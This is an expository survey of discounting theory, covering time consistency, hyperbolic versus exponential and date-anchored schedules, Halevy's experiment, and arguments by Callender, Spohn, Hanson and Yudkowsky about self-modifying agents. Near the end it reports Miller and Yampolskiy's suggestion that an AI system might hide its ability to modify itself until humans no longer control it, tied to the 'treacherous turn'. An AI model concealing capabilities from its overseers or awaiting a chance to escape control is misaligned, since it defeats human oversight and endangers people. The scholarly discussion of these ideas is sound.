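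The same theorem covers an agent that discounts exponentially but can compute only a fixed number of periods ahead. Its cut-off moves forward as time passes, so the agent is not strictly time-consistent. The table shows the most it can lose by changing plans if δ = 0.9. Without a cut-off, the agent would value a reward of 1 in every period at 10 units.

| Periods included in the calculation | Maximum loss |
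|---|---|
| 20 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.0003 |

The theorem's limit on loss is too large to be useful for the agent with a two-period horizon and no other discounting. Each time the agent's cut-off moves, a date goes from no weight to full weight, which adds 1 to the limit. This is more than any reward the agent could collect. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the actual loss is almost as large as the theorem allows.

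### A rate that changes between dates

An agent may discount exponentially within every plan but use different discount factors on different dates. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can have 100 units at step 3 or 110 at step 4. Its discount factor is 0.95 at step 0 and 0.75 at step 1.

| Decision date | Discount factor | Value of 100 at step 3 | Value of 110 at step 4 |
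|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.95 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Step 1 | 0.75 | 56.3 | 46.4 |

The agent first prefers the 110 and later the 100. If it had kept either factor throughout, its preference would not have changed. The reversal happens because the relative weight of steps 3 and 4 changes between the two decision dates, as it does for a hyperbolic discounter. To be time-consistent, an agent that discounts exponentially within each plan must also use the same factor at every decision date.

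At step 0, the agent has a reason to prevent the fall in its discount factor. By its step-0 weights, the change replaces an outcome worth 89.6 with one worth 85.7, so it would accept an immediate loss of up to about 3.9 units to keep its factor at 0.95.

An agent that expects to become more patient also has a reason to prevent the change. If its discount factor were 0.75 at step 0 and rose to 0.95 at step 1, it would initially value the 100 at 42.2 and the 110 at 34.8. Its later self would choose the 110, a loss of about 7.4 by the first self's standard. Gan and colleagues compare the agent to a young person who expects, from observing older people, to care more about the future in middle age but still feels the urge for immediate rewards.

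If the agent cannot prevent the change, it can again treat its later selves as other players. In another of the paper's examples, the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. In equilibrium, the first self makes a move that an agent with a constant factor of either 0.1 or 0.8 would not make. It does this because it knows its successor would not follow the first self's preferred plan.

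Finding such an equilibrium can also be much harder than finding the best plan at a constant rate. With a constant factor, the time needed to compute the best plan grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Gan and colleagues prove that with changing factors, deciding whether any equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst cases the computing time grows faster than any polynomial. They also give an algorithm to find approximate equilibria, in which no self could gain more than a small amount by departing from the plan.

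## The case that any schedule tied to fixed dates is equally stable

Only a constant rate is stable in Strotz's result, because the result covers only schedules whose weights depend on delay. An agent that instead ties its weights to calendar dates will keep to its plans whether or not the weights follow an exponential curve.

### One list of weights for every decision date

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different set of weights on each decision date, and proved which combinations never lead to a change of plan. Let w(t) be the weight of date t on a single fixed list, such as the weights that the agent has on date 0. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when its weights on each decision date s are a positive multiple of that list:

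D(s,t) = c(s) × w(t) for every date t from s onwards.

The multiplier c(s) can vary between decision dates, but on any one decision date it must be the same for all payoff dates.

1. If the weights have this form, the rescaling argument for a constant rate carries over, because c(s) multiplies every plan's total alike. The exponential agent is the case in which w(t) = δ^t and c(s) = δ^(−s).
2. If the weights on some date s do not have this form, either one self cares about a date that the other ignores, or the relative weight of some two dates differs between date 0 and date s. Either way the two selves will disagree about some choice, as they do under an inconsistent delay-based schedule. In the second case, they disagree about a trade priced halfway between the two ratios.

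For example, suppose that on date 0 an agent gives date 5 a weight of 0.8 and date 6 a weight of 0.4, but on date 5 it gives them weights of 1 and 0.7. The ratio of the date 6 weight to the date 5 weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Now suppose the agent can have either 0.6 units on date 5, an amount halfway between those ratios, or one unit on date 6. On date 0 it prefers the 0.6 units, which it values at 0.48, to the one unit, which it values at 0.4. On date 5 it values them at 0.6 and 0.7, so it waits for the full unit.

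The theorem allows any list of weights. An agent could give weights of 1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 to the next four days and ignore everything after that. It would consider a unit on the third day worth 4.5 units on the second, and would still think so when the second day came.

Such an agent also has no reason to rewrite its weights. A constant rate matters to the argument against changing it only because it makes the agent's later selves rank plans as the agent does now. Any list of weights tied to fixed dates does the same, so the argument applies to it too, under the same assumptions.

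### Schedules that are consistent but not exponential

The simplest alternative is a fixed lifetime, which gives equal weight to every period up to some last date and none afterwards. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten periods plans from the start to collect the slowly improving reward, which the agent with the two-period horizon never collected, in the tenth period. It follows that plan and receives 10/11. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designers of a fixed-lifetime agent would have to know its lifetime in advance.

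Their *power* schedule avoids this problem. It gives date t the weight t^(−β), where β is greater than 1 and dates are counted from 1. With β = 2, a unit on date 2 is worth a quarter of a unit on date 1, but a unit on date 101 is worth about 98 per cent of a unit on date 100. Still with β = 2, about half of the weight remaining on date t falls within the next t periods, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

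Lattimore and Hutter see a practical advantage in this. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays. If it discounts exponentially, it will eventually stop experimenting, because the benefit of learning more would come too late to matter. It may then use a worse machine forever, so its total shortfall compared with always using the best machine can grow in proportion to time. A more farsighted schedule can, under certain conditions, keep the agent experimenting long enough for the shortfall to grow more slowly.

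The discount rate can also vary irregularly. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) imagines planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter. He discounts her consumption at 10 per cent a year until 2015 and at 5 per cent from 2015 to 2025, because he expects her to become less impatient. In 2014 he will still apply 5 per cent to the year from 2015 to 2016, so he will not want to change the plan. If he instead always used 10 per cent for the next seven years and 5 per cent afterwards, he would apply 5 per cent to that year in 2008 but 10 per cent in 2014. In 2008 he would plan to give up 100 units in 2015 for 107 in 2016, but in 2014 he would change his mind.

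Rasmusen compares this to interest rates on bonds. Short-term and long-term rates differ, and economists often assume a single rate only to keep their models simple. He regards a constant rate of time preference as the same kind of simplification if the weights are tied to dates. If the weights depend on delay instead, the assumption matters, because without it the agent would change its plans. Rasmusen calls every date-based schedule "exponential", even when the rate varies, so his defence of exponential discounting applies to all of them.

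The same conclusion holds in continuous time. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, defines the discount rate as the rate at which the marginal utility of a given level of consumption falls as its date moves later. He proves that a person is time-consistent exactly when this rate does not depend on when she decides. The rate may still depend on when she consumes and how much. For instance, she could be more impatient when she consumes little and still keep to her plan.

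### What a hyperbolic agent would make of itself

An agent with hyperbolic weights has a reason to rewrite itself. It judges each possible successor by its present weights, so the best successor is one that uses those same weights for the same dates. People often assume that the agent would adopt a constant discount rate instead. This seems to follow from Strotz's result that a constant rate is the only consistent schedule based on delay, but the agent does not have to keep discounting by delay.

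abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, put this in terms of the curve. A hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one point in time. Miller and Yampolskiy give the formula. The original agent weights utility t periods away by 1/(1+t), and its successor weights it by 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the change. The sum t+m is the time from the change to the payoff, so the weight of any given date never changes.

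In the choice between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, the Monday agent wanted to wait, but its Tuesday self took the 16. Suppose the Monday agent instead anchors its successor's discount curve to Monday. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the successor gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3. It values the two payoffs at 8 and 10, as the Monday agent did, and waits.

A successor with δ = 0.9 would also wait, so this choice alone does not show which successor is better. The table adds two more choices. Each entry is the value, by Monday's weights, of the option the successor would choose.

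| Successor | 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | 21 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | 22 on Wednesday or 30 on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged hyperbolic | 8 | 10.5 | 7.33 |
| Constant factor, δ = 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Constant factor, δ = 2/3 | 10 | 10.5 | 7.33 |
| Hyperbola anchored on Monday | 10 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

Only the anchored successor does best in all three cases. No exponential successor can match it, because it would need a constant factor below 0.7 to take the 21 units on Tuesday and above 0.733 to wait for the 30 on Thursday. These requirements differ because, on Monday, a unit on Wednesday is worth two-thirds of a unit on Tuesday, while a unit on Thursday is worth three-quarters of a unit on Wednesday.

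### A successor that grows more patient

The anchored successor soon stops behaving like its predecessor. After m periods, it values a unit one period later at (1+m)/(2+m) of an immediate unit, and this factor rises towards 1 as m grows.

| Periods since the change | Factor for the next period | Matching discount rate | Payoff next period worth 10 units now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 100% | 20 |
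| 1 | 0.667 | 50% | 15 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 10% | 11 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 1% | 10.1 |

An unchanged hyperbolic agent would have a factor of 0.5 on each of these dates. The successor becomes more patient because its predecessor cared almost equally about consecutive days in the far future. On the day of the change, the predecessor gave days 99 and 100 weights of 1/100 and 1/101, and the successor still uses those weights when day 99 arrives.

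Someone who observed only the successor's short-term choices on day 99 could mistake it for an exponential discounter. The successor values a unit ten days later at 0.909, and an agent with a constant factor of 0.990 would value it at about 0.905. For a unit a hundred days later, the successor's weight is 0.5 and the exponential agent's is about 0.37.

The date on which the agent anchors its curve permanently affects its choices. If it waited until Tuesday, it would fix Tuesday's weights of 1 and 1/2 and take the 16 units, so on Monday it has a reason to make the change at once. Two otherwise identical hyperbolic agents that anchor their curves on different days will each be stable, but they will keep disagreeing about some choices.

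Miller and Yampolskiy suggest reasons why an AI system might nevertheless delay the change or never make it. It might dislike altering itself, or it might hide its ability to do so until humans no longer control it. If it were racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, spending even a few nanoseconds on the change could leave it with fewer of them.

Even after anchoring, the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so an agent that expects at least one unit of utility in every period forever cannot compare its plans by their totals. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the weights to a power β slightly above 1, which makes their sum finite. If an agent that gives weight 1/(1+d)^β to a delay of d anchors its curve and counts the day of the change as date 1, its weight for date t is t^(−β), which is the power schedule.

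The disagreement could also end in another way, which abramdemski proposed as a hypothesis about people. The present self could accept its later selves' preferences, instead of forcing its own on them, and settle on a constant rate. Any constant rate would work, and advice to "live in the present" comes close to a discount factor of zero. In reply to comments, however, abramdemski conceded that the evidence might point to people having little inconsistency to resolve.

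This second route leads to exponential discounting, but a hyperbolic agent would not choose it if the anchored curve were available. In the table, each constant factor gives the agent less than the anchored curve does in at least one case. A person may still settle on a constant rate through upbringing, as Strotz supposed, without having chosen it based on her earlier preferences.

### Any two properties imply the third

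The anchored hyperbola is time-consistent, but it is neither stationary nor time-invariant. Halevy proved a general relation between these three properties. Let X and Y be two rewards, with Y arriving a day after X, and consider three possible preferences:

- (a) On day 0, the agent prefers X on day 0 to Y on day 1.
- (b) On day 0, it prefers X on day 10 to Y on day 11.
- (c) On day 10, it prefers X on day 10 to Y on day 11.

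If the agent is stationary, (a) and (b) are either both true or both false, because they differ only in the dates of the rewards. If it is time-invariant, (a) and (c) are both true or both false, because the decision date and the rewards shift by the same amount. If it is time-consistent, (b) and (c) are both true or both false, because only the decision date changes. Any two of these properties therefore make (a), (b) and (c) all true or all false. This holds for any rewards, any gap between them and any shift in time, so an agent with two of the properties must have the third.

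An agent can therefore have none, one or all three of the properties, but never exactly two. The table applies this to four schedules, the last of which Gan and colleagues studied.

| Schedule | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a constant factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, moving with the present | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, anchored to a date | no | no | yes |
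| Exponential, with a factor that changes between decision dates | yes | no | no |

The constant rate is special because it is consistent without reference to any date. An exponential agent can apply the same rule every day, with no record of when it began, and still agree with the plan it made the day before. An agent with an anchored hyperbola has to know how long ago it made the change. The constant rate therefore has the advantage that the agent has less to remember, but an agent that knows the date can be just as stable with another schedule.

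The same discount curve can make an agent stable or unstable, depending on how time is measured. Rasmusen uses the curve 1/(1+0.1t), whose yearly discount rate falls from 10 per cent in the first year to about 7 per cent in the sixth. A person with this curve will change her plans if t is the delay from the present, but will keep to them if t counts years from a fixed date.

### Halevy's experiment

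To tell such people apart, Halevy questioned the same subjects twice. They were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, and he ran the experiment in their weekly tutorials so that collecting a later payment would take no extra effort. Each student chose between $100 at an earlier date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, in steps of $1. The point at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much she required for waiting. Halevy recorded three such points:

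- in week 0, for a choice between that day and a week later;
- in week 0, for a choice between week 4 and week 5;
- in week 4, for a choice between that day and a week later.

A student was stationary if her two answers in week 0 were equal, time-invariant if her answer about an immediate payment was the same in both weeks, and time-consistent if her two answers about weeks 4 and 5 were equal. Halevy also used lists in which the earlier payment was $10. He paid most students according to those lists and a few in each tutorial according to the $100 lists.

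In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the earlier or later answers about weeks 4 and 5 would count, so students might have repeated their answers just to avoid the risk of the toss. In a second version, Halevy returned after five weeks without having told the students what he would ask them to do, and paid them only for their new answers about those weeks. After excluding students who missed the second part or gave unusable answers, he analysed 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second version. The table shows the results for $100.

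| Properties of the student's choices | Main experiment (117) | Second version (59) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only time-invariant | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Only stationary | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time-consistent | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

By this count, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second version were time-consistent. Halevy's summary that at least half were consistent depends on treating answers within $1 of each other as equal, which raises the shares to 60 and 56 per cent. The looser count is reasonable, because a student who is indifferent at one step of the list could switch there or at the next.

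Only three students in the main experiment and five in the second version fitted the usual description of a hyperbolic discounter, who has the same preferences every day but is more impatient about immediate payments than distant ones. Many more students were inconsistent because their patience changed between the two sessions. When Halevy first asked students in the main experiment about an immediate payment, they required $103.68 on average to wait a week. Four weeks later, they required $104.92.

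Some of this change may have come from a need for cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one of the two sessions, and only four of them were time-invariant. Halevy also suggests why some students were consistent without being stationary. A student may at first doubt that the experimenter will pay her, and so prefer money today to more money next week. If she assumes that a payment in week 4 will be available, she may be willing to wait until week 5 for more, and she can still be willing to wait when week 4 arrives.

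These explanations limit what the experiment can show about discounting. It measured choices about money, and a student who is short of cash may want $100 now without caring any less about her future utility. The results also describe people and have no bearing on what an ideal agent would do, which depends on the theorems.

### Schwarz's objection to the three-way result

Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that time invariance is a stronger condition than it appears. His example is someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like one today. She also knows that she will have wine in nine days, so she would rather not have any in ten days.

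Her preferences are not stationary, because moving the choice from today to day 10 reverses them. They are time-consistent, since on day 10, having drunk wine the day before, she still prefers to go without. By Halevy's result, they cannot be time-invariant, and she does want wine today but will not want it on day 10. Yet her tastes have not changed in any ordinary sense, since on both days she likes wine after a day without it and dislikes it after a day with it.

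Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definition of invariance assumes *separability across time*, meaning that a person's preference between X on one date and Y on another doesn't depend on anything else that happens in their life, before or after the choice. Halevy says in a footnote that he imposes no separability restrictions, but Schwarz thinks he does. If we instead define preferences over whole histories, including the past, the wine drinker is time-invariant and time-consistent but not stationary, so the first two properties no longer imply the third.

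The example is consistent with Halevy's proof, because the wine drinker does not meet his definition of time invariance. But it shows that a person can fail to meet that definition even when her basic tastes stay the same. The same could happen in the experiment, where a student's need for money in week 4 may depend on what she has spent since week 0.

The objection doesn't affect the case for date-based schedules, because Lattimore and Hutter's theorem concerns the weights on each day's utility, and a day's utility can depend on what happened before. The wine drinker could even discount exponentially. If a glass adds 1 unit to a day's utility when she drank none the day before and subtracts 1 when she drank some, she will want wine today and none on day 10 at any constant discount factor above zero.

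## The case that disagreement with one's later self is no fault

A hyperbolic agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to tie its discount weights to fixed dates. Whether the agent was irrational before the change is a separate question that needs its own argument. Two business partners who disagree about how fast to expand can both be rational, even though each would gain, by his own standard, if the other came to share his view, and would bring this about if he could do so easily.

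Miller and Yampolskiy hold that an agent is not at fault for disagreeing with its later self. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as a succession of separate selves whose preferences may be incompatible. Many economists and philosophers disagree and treat a constant discount rate as a requirement of reason, though the economist who introduced the model did not treat it as one.

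### How a convenient assumption became a norm

Early economists objected to discounting itself, whatever its shape. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons wrote that a being of perfect good sense would count future pleasures as much as present ones, after allowing for their uncertainty. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021) traces how economists came to accept discounting, but only at a constant rate.

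The constant discount rate in Samuelson's 1937 model mainly made the mathematics easier, and he offered no argument that people ought to discount that way. He stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary and doubted that economists could learn much from studying a person who satisfied them. He also disavowed any connection between utility in his model and welfare. He wrote that the idea that such work could influence ethical judgments of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a preprint of a later paper by Callender, also quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called discounting later utility "ethically indefensible".

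Strotz's 1955 result gave economists a reason to prefer a constant rate, since a person who discounts by delay at a varying rate may abandon her plans. Others then derived exponential discounting from axioms, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for expected utility. In a well-known system by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1982), four of the five axioms are standard conditions for a well-defined utility function, and the fifth is stationarity. A recent textbook calls them "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

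Like Schwarz, however, Callender finds little appeal in stationarity itself. Someone can violate it, for instance, just because she likes to alternate fish and vegetables. The case for treating stationarity as a norm therefore depends on showing that people who violate it come to some harm.

### A trader who profits from a change of mind

The harm economists usually have in mind is exploitation. Take the agent with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + delay) and the payoffs of 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of some good, and each unit gives the agent one unit of utility. The agent holds a ticket for the 16 units, and a trader holds a ticket for the 30 units.

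1. On Monday, the trader offers to exchange tickets for a fee of 1 unit. The agent values its own ticket at 8 and the trader's at 10, so it accepts.
2. On Tuesday, the trader offers to exchange them back for a fee of 0.5 units. The agent now values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it accepts again.

The agent ends up with its original ticket and has paid 1.5 units for nothing. An agent with δ = 0.9 would also pay the fee on Monday, but on Tuesday it would value the 30 at 27 and keep it rather than exchange it for the 16.

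The trader can charge the hyperbolic agent almost 2 units on Monday and almost 1 on Tuesday, but he can't ruin it with these two tickets, because its preference between two dated payoffs reverses only once as they approach. He needs new tickets to profit again. By contrast, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might keep paying to trade the same three goods until she had nothing left.

The argument also requires that a person's preferences actually reverse over time. Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. These preferences are not stationary. But Callender (2023) points out in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* that nobody can exploit such a person if she still wants to wait once the year has passed.

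Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens and colleagues (2017), who questioned people twice. They found that 43.4 per cent were time-inconsistent, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. Those who were inconsistent but stationary were more likely to be short of cash, and had suffered unexpected losses of income. Changing one's mind after such a loss may be rational.

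An agent that will reverse its preference may still avoid losing anything to the trader. A sophisticated agent foresees on Monday that it will exchange the tickets back on Tuesday. Accepting the first trade would leave it with the 16 minus both fees, which is worth 8 − 1 − 0.25 = 6.75 by Monday's weights. Refusing is worth 8, so it refuses, though it still fails to get the 30 that it wants on Monday.

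Foresight does not protect the agent completely, though. Suppose it starts with the ticket for the 30 and knows that on Tuesday the trader will offer to swap it for the 16, for a fee of 0.5. It foresees that it will accept, leaving it with an outcome it values on Monday at 7.75 instead of 10. On Monday it would therefore pay him up to 2.25 units to stay away. If he charges 2 and keeps his promise, the agent has paid 2 units to keep a ticket it already had. An agent with δ = 0.9 would pay nothing, because it would turn him down on Tuesday anyway.

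So exploitation is possible, but it is less clear that being exploitable is irrational. Callender notes that the trader must know that the agent will change its mind and at what prices. We rarely meet such traders, so it may be reasonable to assume that we won't. The opportunity for profit may also be tiny. An agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 is inconsistent (a final weight of 0.25 would make it consistent), but a trader could profit from the difference only at prices within a narrow range.

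The economist Robin Hanson (2001) raised another difficulty in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*. He observed that the same arguments apply to any group that does not behave like a single rational mind, yet people worry little about groups being exploited. Suppose Ann owns the ticket on Monday and passes it to Ben for Tuesday. If Ann prefers the 30 and Ben the 16, the trader can collect a fee from each of them, but neither has made a mistake. The trades show that an agent can lose money when its selves disagree. To show that the disagreement is irrational, we would also need a reason why one agent's selves must agree when Ann and Ben need not.

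### Deriving a constant rate from neutrality about time

The threat of exploitation also cannot single out the constant rate, because an agent with any date-based schedule keeps to its plans, so the trader cannot exploit it. Defenders of the constant rate need a further reason not to care about particular dates. Callender tried to give them the best argument he could, although he does not accept it.

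The argument starts from *temporal neutrality*, the view that the timing of a benefit does not matter in itself. Callender separates two versions of this view, using a distinction that the philosopher John McTaggart made in 1908. An event's position relative to the present (past, present or future) changes, while its date stays the same. A person may be neutral about an event's position relative to the present, about its date, or about both.

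Suppose that on day 0 an agent prefers 10 units that day to 12 units on day 3.

1. If it is neutral towards dates, it will have the same preference when the present and both payoffs move five days later. So on day 5 it prefers 10 units that day to 12 units on day 8.
2. If it is neutral towards the present, moving only the decision date makes no difference. So on day 0 it already prefers 10 units on day 5 to 12 units on day 8.
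3. On day 0, therefore, moving both payoffs by five days leaves their ranking unchanged. This is stationarity, and Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms then yield an exponential schedule.

The steps use Halevy's result that time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity. Callender adds neutrality towards dates as a reason for time invariance, and neutrality towards the present as a reason for time consistency. In his earlier paper, he based time consistency on the threat of exploitation instead.

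If the argument works, it rules out the anchored hyperbola and every other irregular date-based schedule. But the philosophers who defended neutrality wanted more than a constant rate. Henry Sidgwick thought that his feelings next year should matter as much to him as his feelings next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls denied that when something happens is itself a reason to care more or less about it. Both views count against any discount factor below 1. Callender acknowledges that a stricter form of neutrality would require a discount rate of zero.

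An agent with δ = 0.9 passes all three steps, but it still values a unit less merely because it comes later. Anyone persuaded by Sidgwick's reasons should give up discounting altogether, so a defender of δ = 0.9 has already rejected much of what made neutrality attractive.

### Callender's objections to the norm

Callender doubts that a rational person must honour her earlier preferences, since tastes, values and circumstances change. We would find someone strange if he said he bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years ago. The philosopher Brian Hedden considered, and later rejected, the reply that only a person's ultimate preferences need to stay constant. On this view, someone who switches from coffee ice cream to chocolate may always have wanted whichever flavour she enjoyed most. Callender objects that we could redescribe any apparent inconsistency in this way, so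 no experiment could show that anyone had broken the rule.

Another possible reply is to defer to a person's higher-order preferences, meaning her preferences about what to prefer. Callender prefers chocolate now, but he might want to be the sort of person who likes coffee, which seems more sophisticated. He sees no reason why such a wish should always take priority, because people often revise their higher-order preferences based on what they actually enjoy.

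These examples show that a person can reverse a preference without being irrational. They are a weaker defense of the hyperbolic agent, which reverses its Monday preference on Tuesday even if its tastes and circumstances stay the same. The agent can calculate this reversal in advance from its own discount schedule, whereas the car buyer could hardly have predicted his taste ten years later.

Callender also questions neutrality towards dates. Its defenders accept caring about a date because of something that comes with it, such as a birthday or a greater risk, and object only to caring about the date itself. He thinks this distinction fails in practice. He once drove a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use the fuel. People who know that they are ageing have a similar reason to discount some later benefits. If ageing follows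 from the laws of nature, we can separate it from the passage of time only by imagining a world very unlike ours. Callender sees no reason why people in our world should discount as they would in that one.

The philosopher Katie Steele replied that we can count such effects as part of an outcome's utility. Ageing would then lower u(t), the utility of a later period, and leave its weight unchanged. Only time preferences that shift with the present would be left to judge. Callender likes this reply because it directs attention to the real worry, that people change their preferences merely because the present has moved. But the constant rate would then apply to a quantity that experiments can rarely isolate.

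He also concedes that the rule makes sense in some cases, though he suspects they are rare. When you set an alarm for work, you can be fairly sure that in the morning you will still want an income and that eight hours of ageing won't matter, so it is reasonable not to choose preferences that will defeat your own plan.

### An argument from not knowing the date

Spohn's *Indexical utility* (2024) defends a constant rate without appealing to exploitation or neutrality. He starts from the fact that "I get $100 in a week" and "I get $100 on 8 November" can have different utilities for someone who is unsure of the date. The utility of the first is *indexical*, because what the sentence refers to depends on when someone says it. Indexical thoughts also affect action. A man who wants to attend a noon meeting will leave his office only when he realises that it is noon now.

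Let u(n) be the utility of receiving a reward n periods from now, and v(t) the utility of receiving it on date t. Suppose the agent is unsure whether date t is n or n+1 periods away, and gives these possibilities probabilities x and 1−x, both above zero. Spohn argues that the dated utility is then an average of the indexical ones:

v(t) = x·u(n) + (1−x)·u(n+1)

v(t+1) = x·u(n+1) + (1−x)·u(n+2)

If the agent knew the date, the ratio v(t+1)/v(t) would equal either u(n+1)/u(n) or u(n+2)/u(n+1). Spohn assumes that it still equals one of these two ratios when the agent does not know the date, because he sees no reason why the discount between two dates should depend on uncertainty about the current date. But the equations imply that v(t+1)/v(t) is a weighted average of the two ratios, with a positive weight on each, so it can equal one of them only if they are the same. If this holds at every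 delay, the discount factor is constant.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption is hard to justify. Take an agent with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 that thinks date t is equally likely to be today or tomorrow. It values a one-unit reward at 0.75 if it arrives on date t and at about 0.417 if it arrives a day later. The ratio of the second value to the first is about 0.556, while the true ratio is 0.5 if t is today and about 0.667 if t is tomorrow. Spohn's assumption excludes 0.556, but the agent reached it by averaging utilities as he recommends. The agent knows that the true ratio is one of those two numbers, but the ratio of two averages need not equal either. Similarly, a driver who is equally likely to travel at 30 or 50 miles an hour can expect to cover 40 miles in an hour, even though he will not drive at 40.

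Spohn denies that his argument is circular, since his assumption concerns dated utilities and his conclusion concerns indexical ones. But an agent satisfies the assumption only if its discount factor is already constant, so a hyperbolic discounter has no independent reason to accept it.

The argument also assumes that indexical utilities stay the same as time passes, which Spohn identifies with time invariance. This assumption excludes date-based schedules from the start. A constant rate is still convenient, because an exponential agent that doesn't know the date can compare two dated rewards. One unit on the later date is worth the same fraction of a unit on the earlier date, however far away the two dates are. Spohn is unsure how much his argument adds to the older ones, since people seldom make economic plans without knowing the date.

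### Whether two selves may disagree as two people do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, defends the stricter view. In a comment on his post *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he called dynamic inconsistency "Always Wrong", partly because it always makes an agent unstable under reflection. In his example, we would like to commit in advance to punishing people who hurt us, but once the harm is done we would rather save ourselves the effort. He argued that an agent able to modify itself would remove that reluctance.

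Hanson defended the opposite view in a later forum discussion with Wei Dai. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains the proposal they were discussing, which was Hanson's idea that agents should treat the way they came to exist as evidence when they form beliefs. Dai asked whether the same should hold for values. Hanson thought not, because values, unlike beliefs, are about the agent rather than the world, so they may reasonably change when the agent changes and the world does not. Dai answered that changing one's values leads to inconsistent decisions at different times. Hanson called such conflicts "unfortunate, but hardly irrational", and argued that if two people can rationally have different preferences at the same time, so can one person at different times.

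Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be partly right, because Yudkowsky's point about stability is about how an agent would modify itself, while Hanson's is about whether the agent is at fault. Instability shows a fault only if a rational agent must be content with its own utility function, which Hanson denies.

Another participant in the discussion argued that people who could easily bind their future selves, and had no objection to doing so, would be irrational not to. The reply was that a slave owner would also like his slave to share his preferences, and that we should perhaps not treat our future selves as slaves. But even an agent that respects its later self's preferences may have reason to bind it. In the ticket example, suppose the Monday self saves 1.5 units for Tuesday on condition that the Tuesday self waits for the 30.

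| | Value without the agreement | Value with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monday self | 8 | 10 − 1.5 + 0.75 = 9.25 |
| Tuesday self | 16 | 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 |

Both selves gain from the agreement, but unless something enforces it, the Tuesday self would keep the 1.5 units and take the 16 as well. Two rational people in this position would want a binding contract. So if the selves are like separate people, their disagreement is not irrational, but the agent still has a reason to self-modify.

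The comparison between later selves and other people also has limits. Making a decision takes time, so an agent must include at least some of its later moments. The Monday self can also bind the Tuesday self but not the other way round, whereas two people can usually bargain. These differences explain why we care more about agreement within one life than between two. They do not settle how much agreement reason requires, since a self can last long enough to make a decision and still differ from the self of a week later.

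### Why an inconsistent agent might leave itself unchanged

Yudkowsky's claim that inconsistency *always* brings instability is too strong. A hyperbolic agent gains nothing by rewriting itself if its present and later selves agree about every choice ahead, as they would if the Tuesday payoff were only 14 units. Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AI system with inconsistent preferences might not change them even when its selves do disagree. The system still wants the change in only some of these cases.

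In two of the six cases, the system would still want the change but something prevents it. The system's creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps to protect a function they believed matched humanity's needs. Or, because of time dilation in Einstein's theory of relativity, the system may have no absolute measure of elapsed time to which it could tie its weights.

The last section mentioned two more, which are both reasons for delay. The system may be racing to claim resources, or it may be hiding its ability to modify itself. Miller and Yampolskiy connect such hiding to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system turns against humanity once it is strong enough to win. In both cases the change has value to the system, but something else is worth more to it at the moment.

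Delay can also become permanent without any such reason, because the inconsistency that motivates a hyperbolic agent to rewrite itself can also keep it from doing so. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit on the day it makes the change and 0.4 units on each day it doesn't. Changing tomorrow means losing 0.4 today and 1 tomorrow, which the agent values today as a loss of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. That is less than the loss of 1 from changing today and the roughly 0.93 from waiting two days, so it plans to change tomorrow. If it is naive, it will make the same plan every day and never carry it out, and after ten days it will have lost 4 units to avoid losing 1.

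The system may also be able to bind its later self in another way, such as by setting a penalty for taking the 16. Rewriting its weights would then bring no further benefit for that choice, but this lack of benefit would not prevent the system from rewriting them or make it prefer not to.

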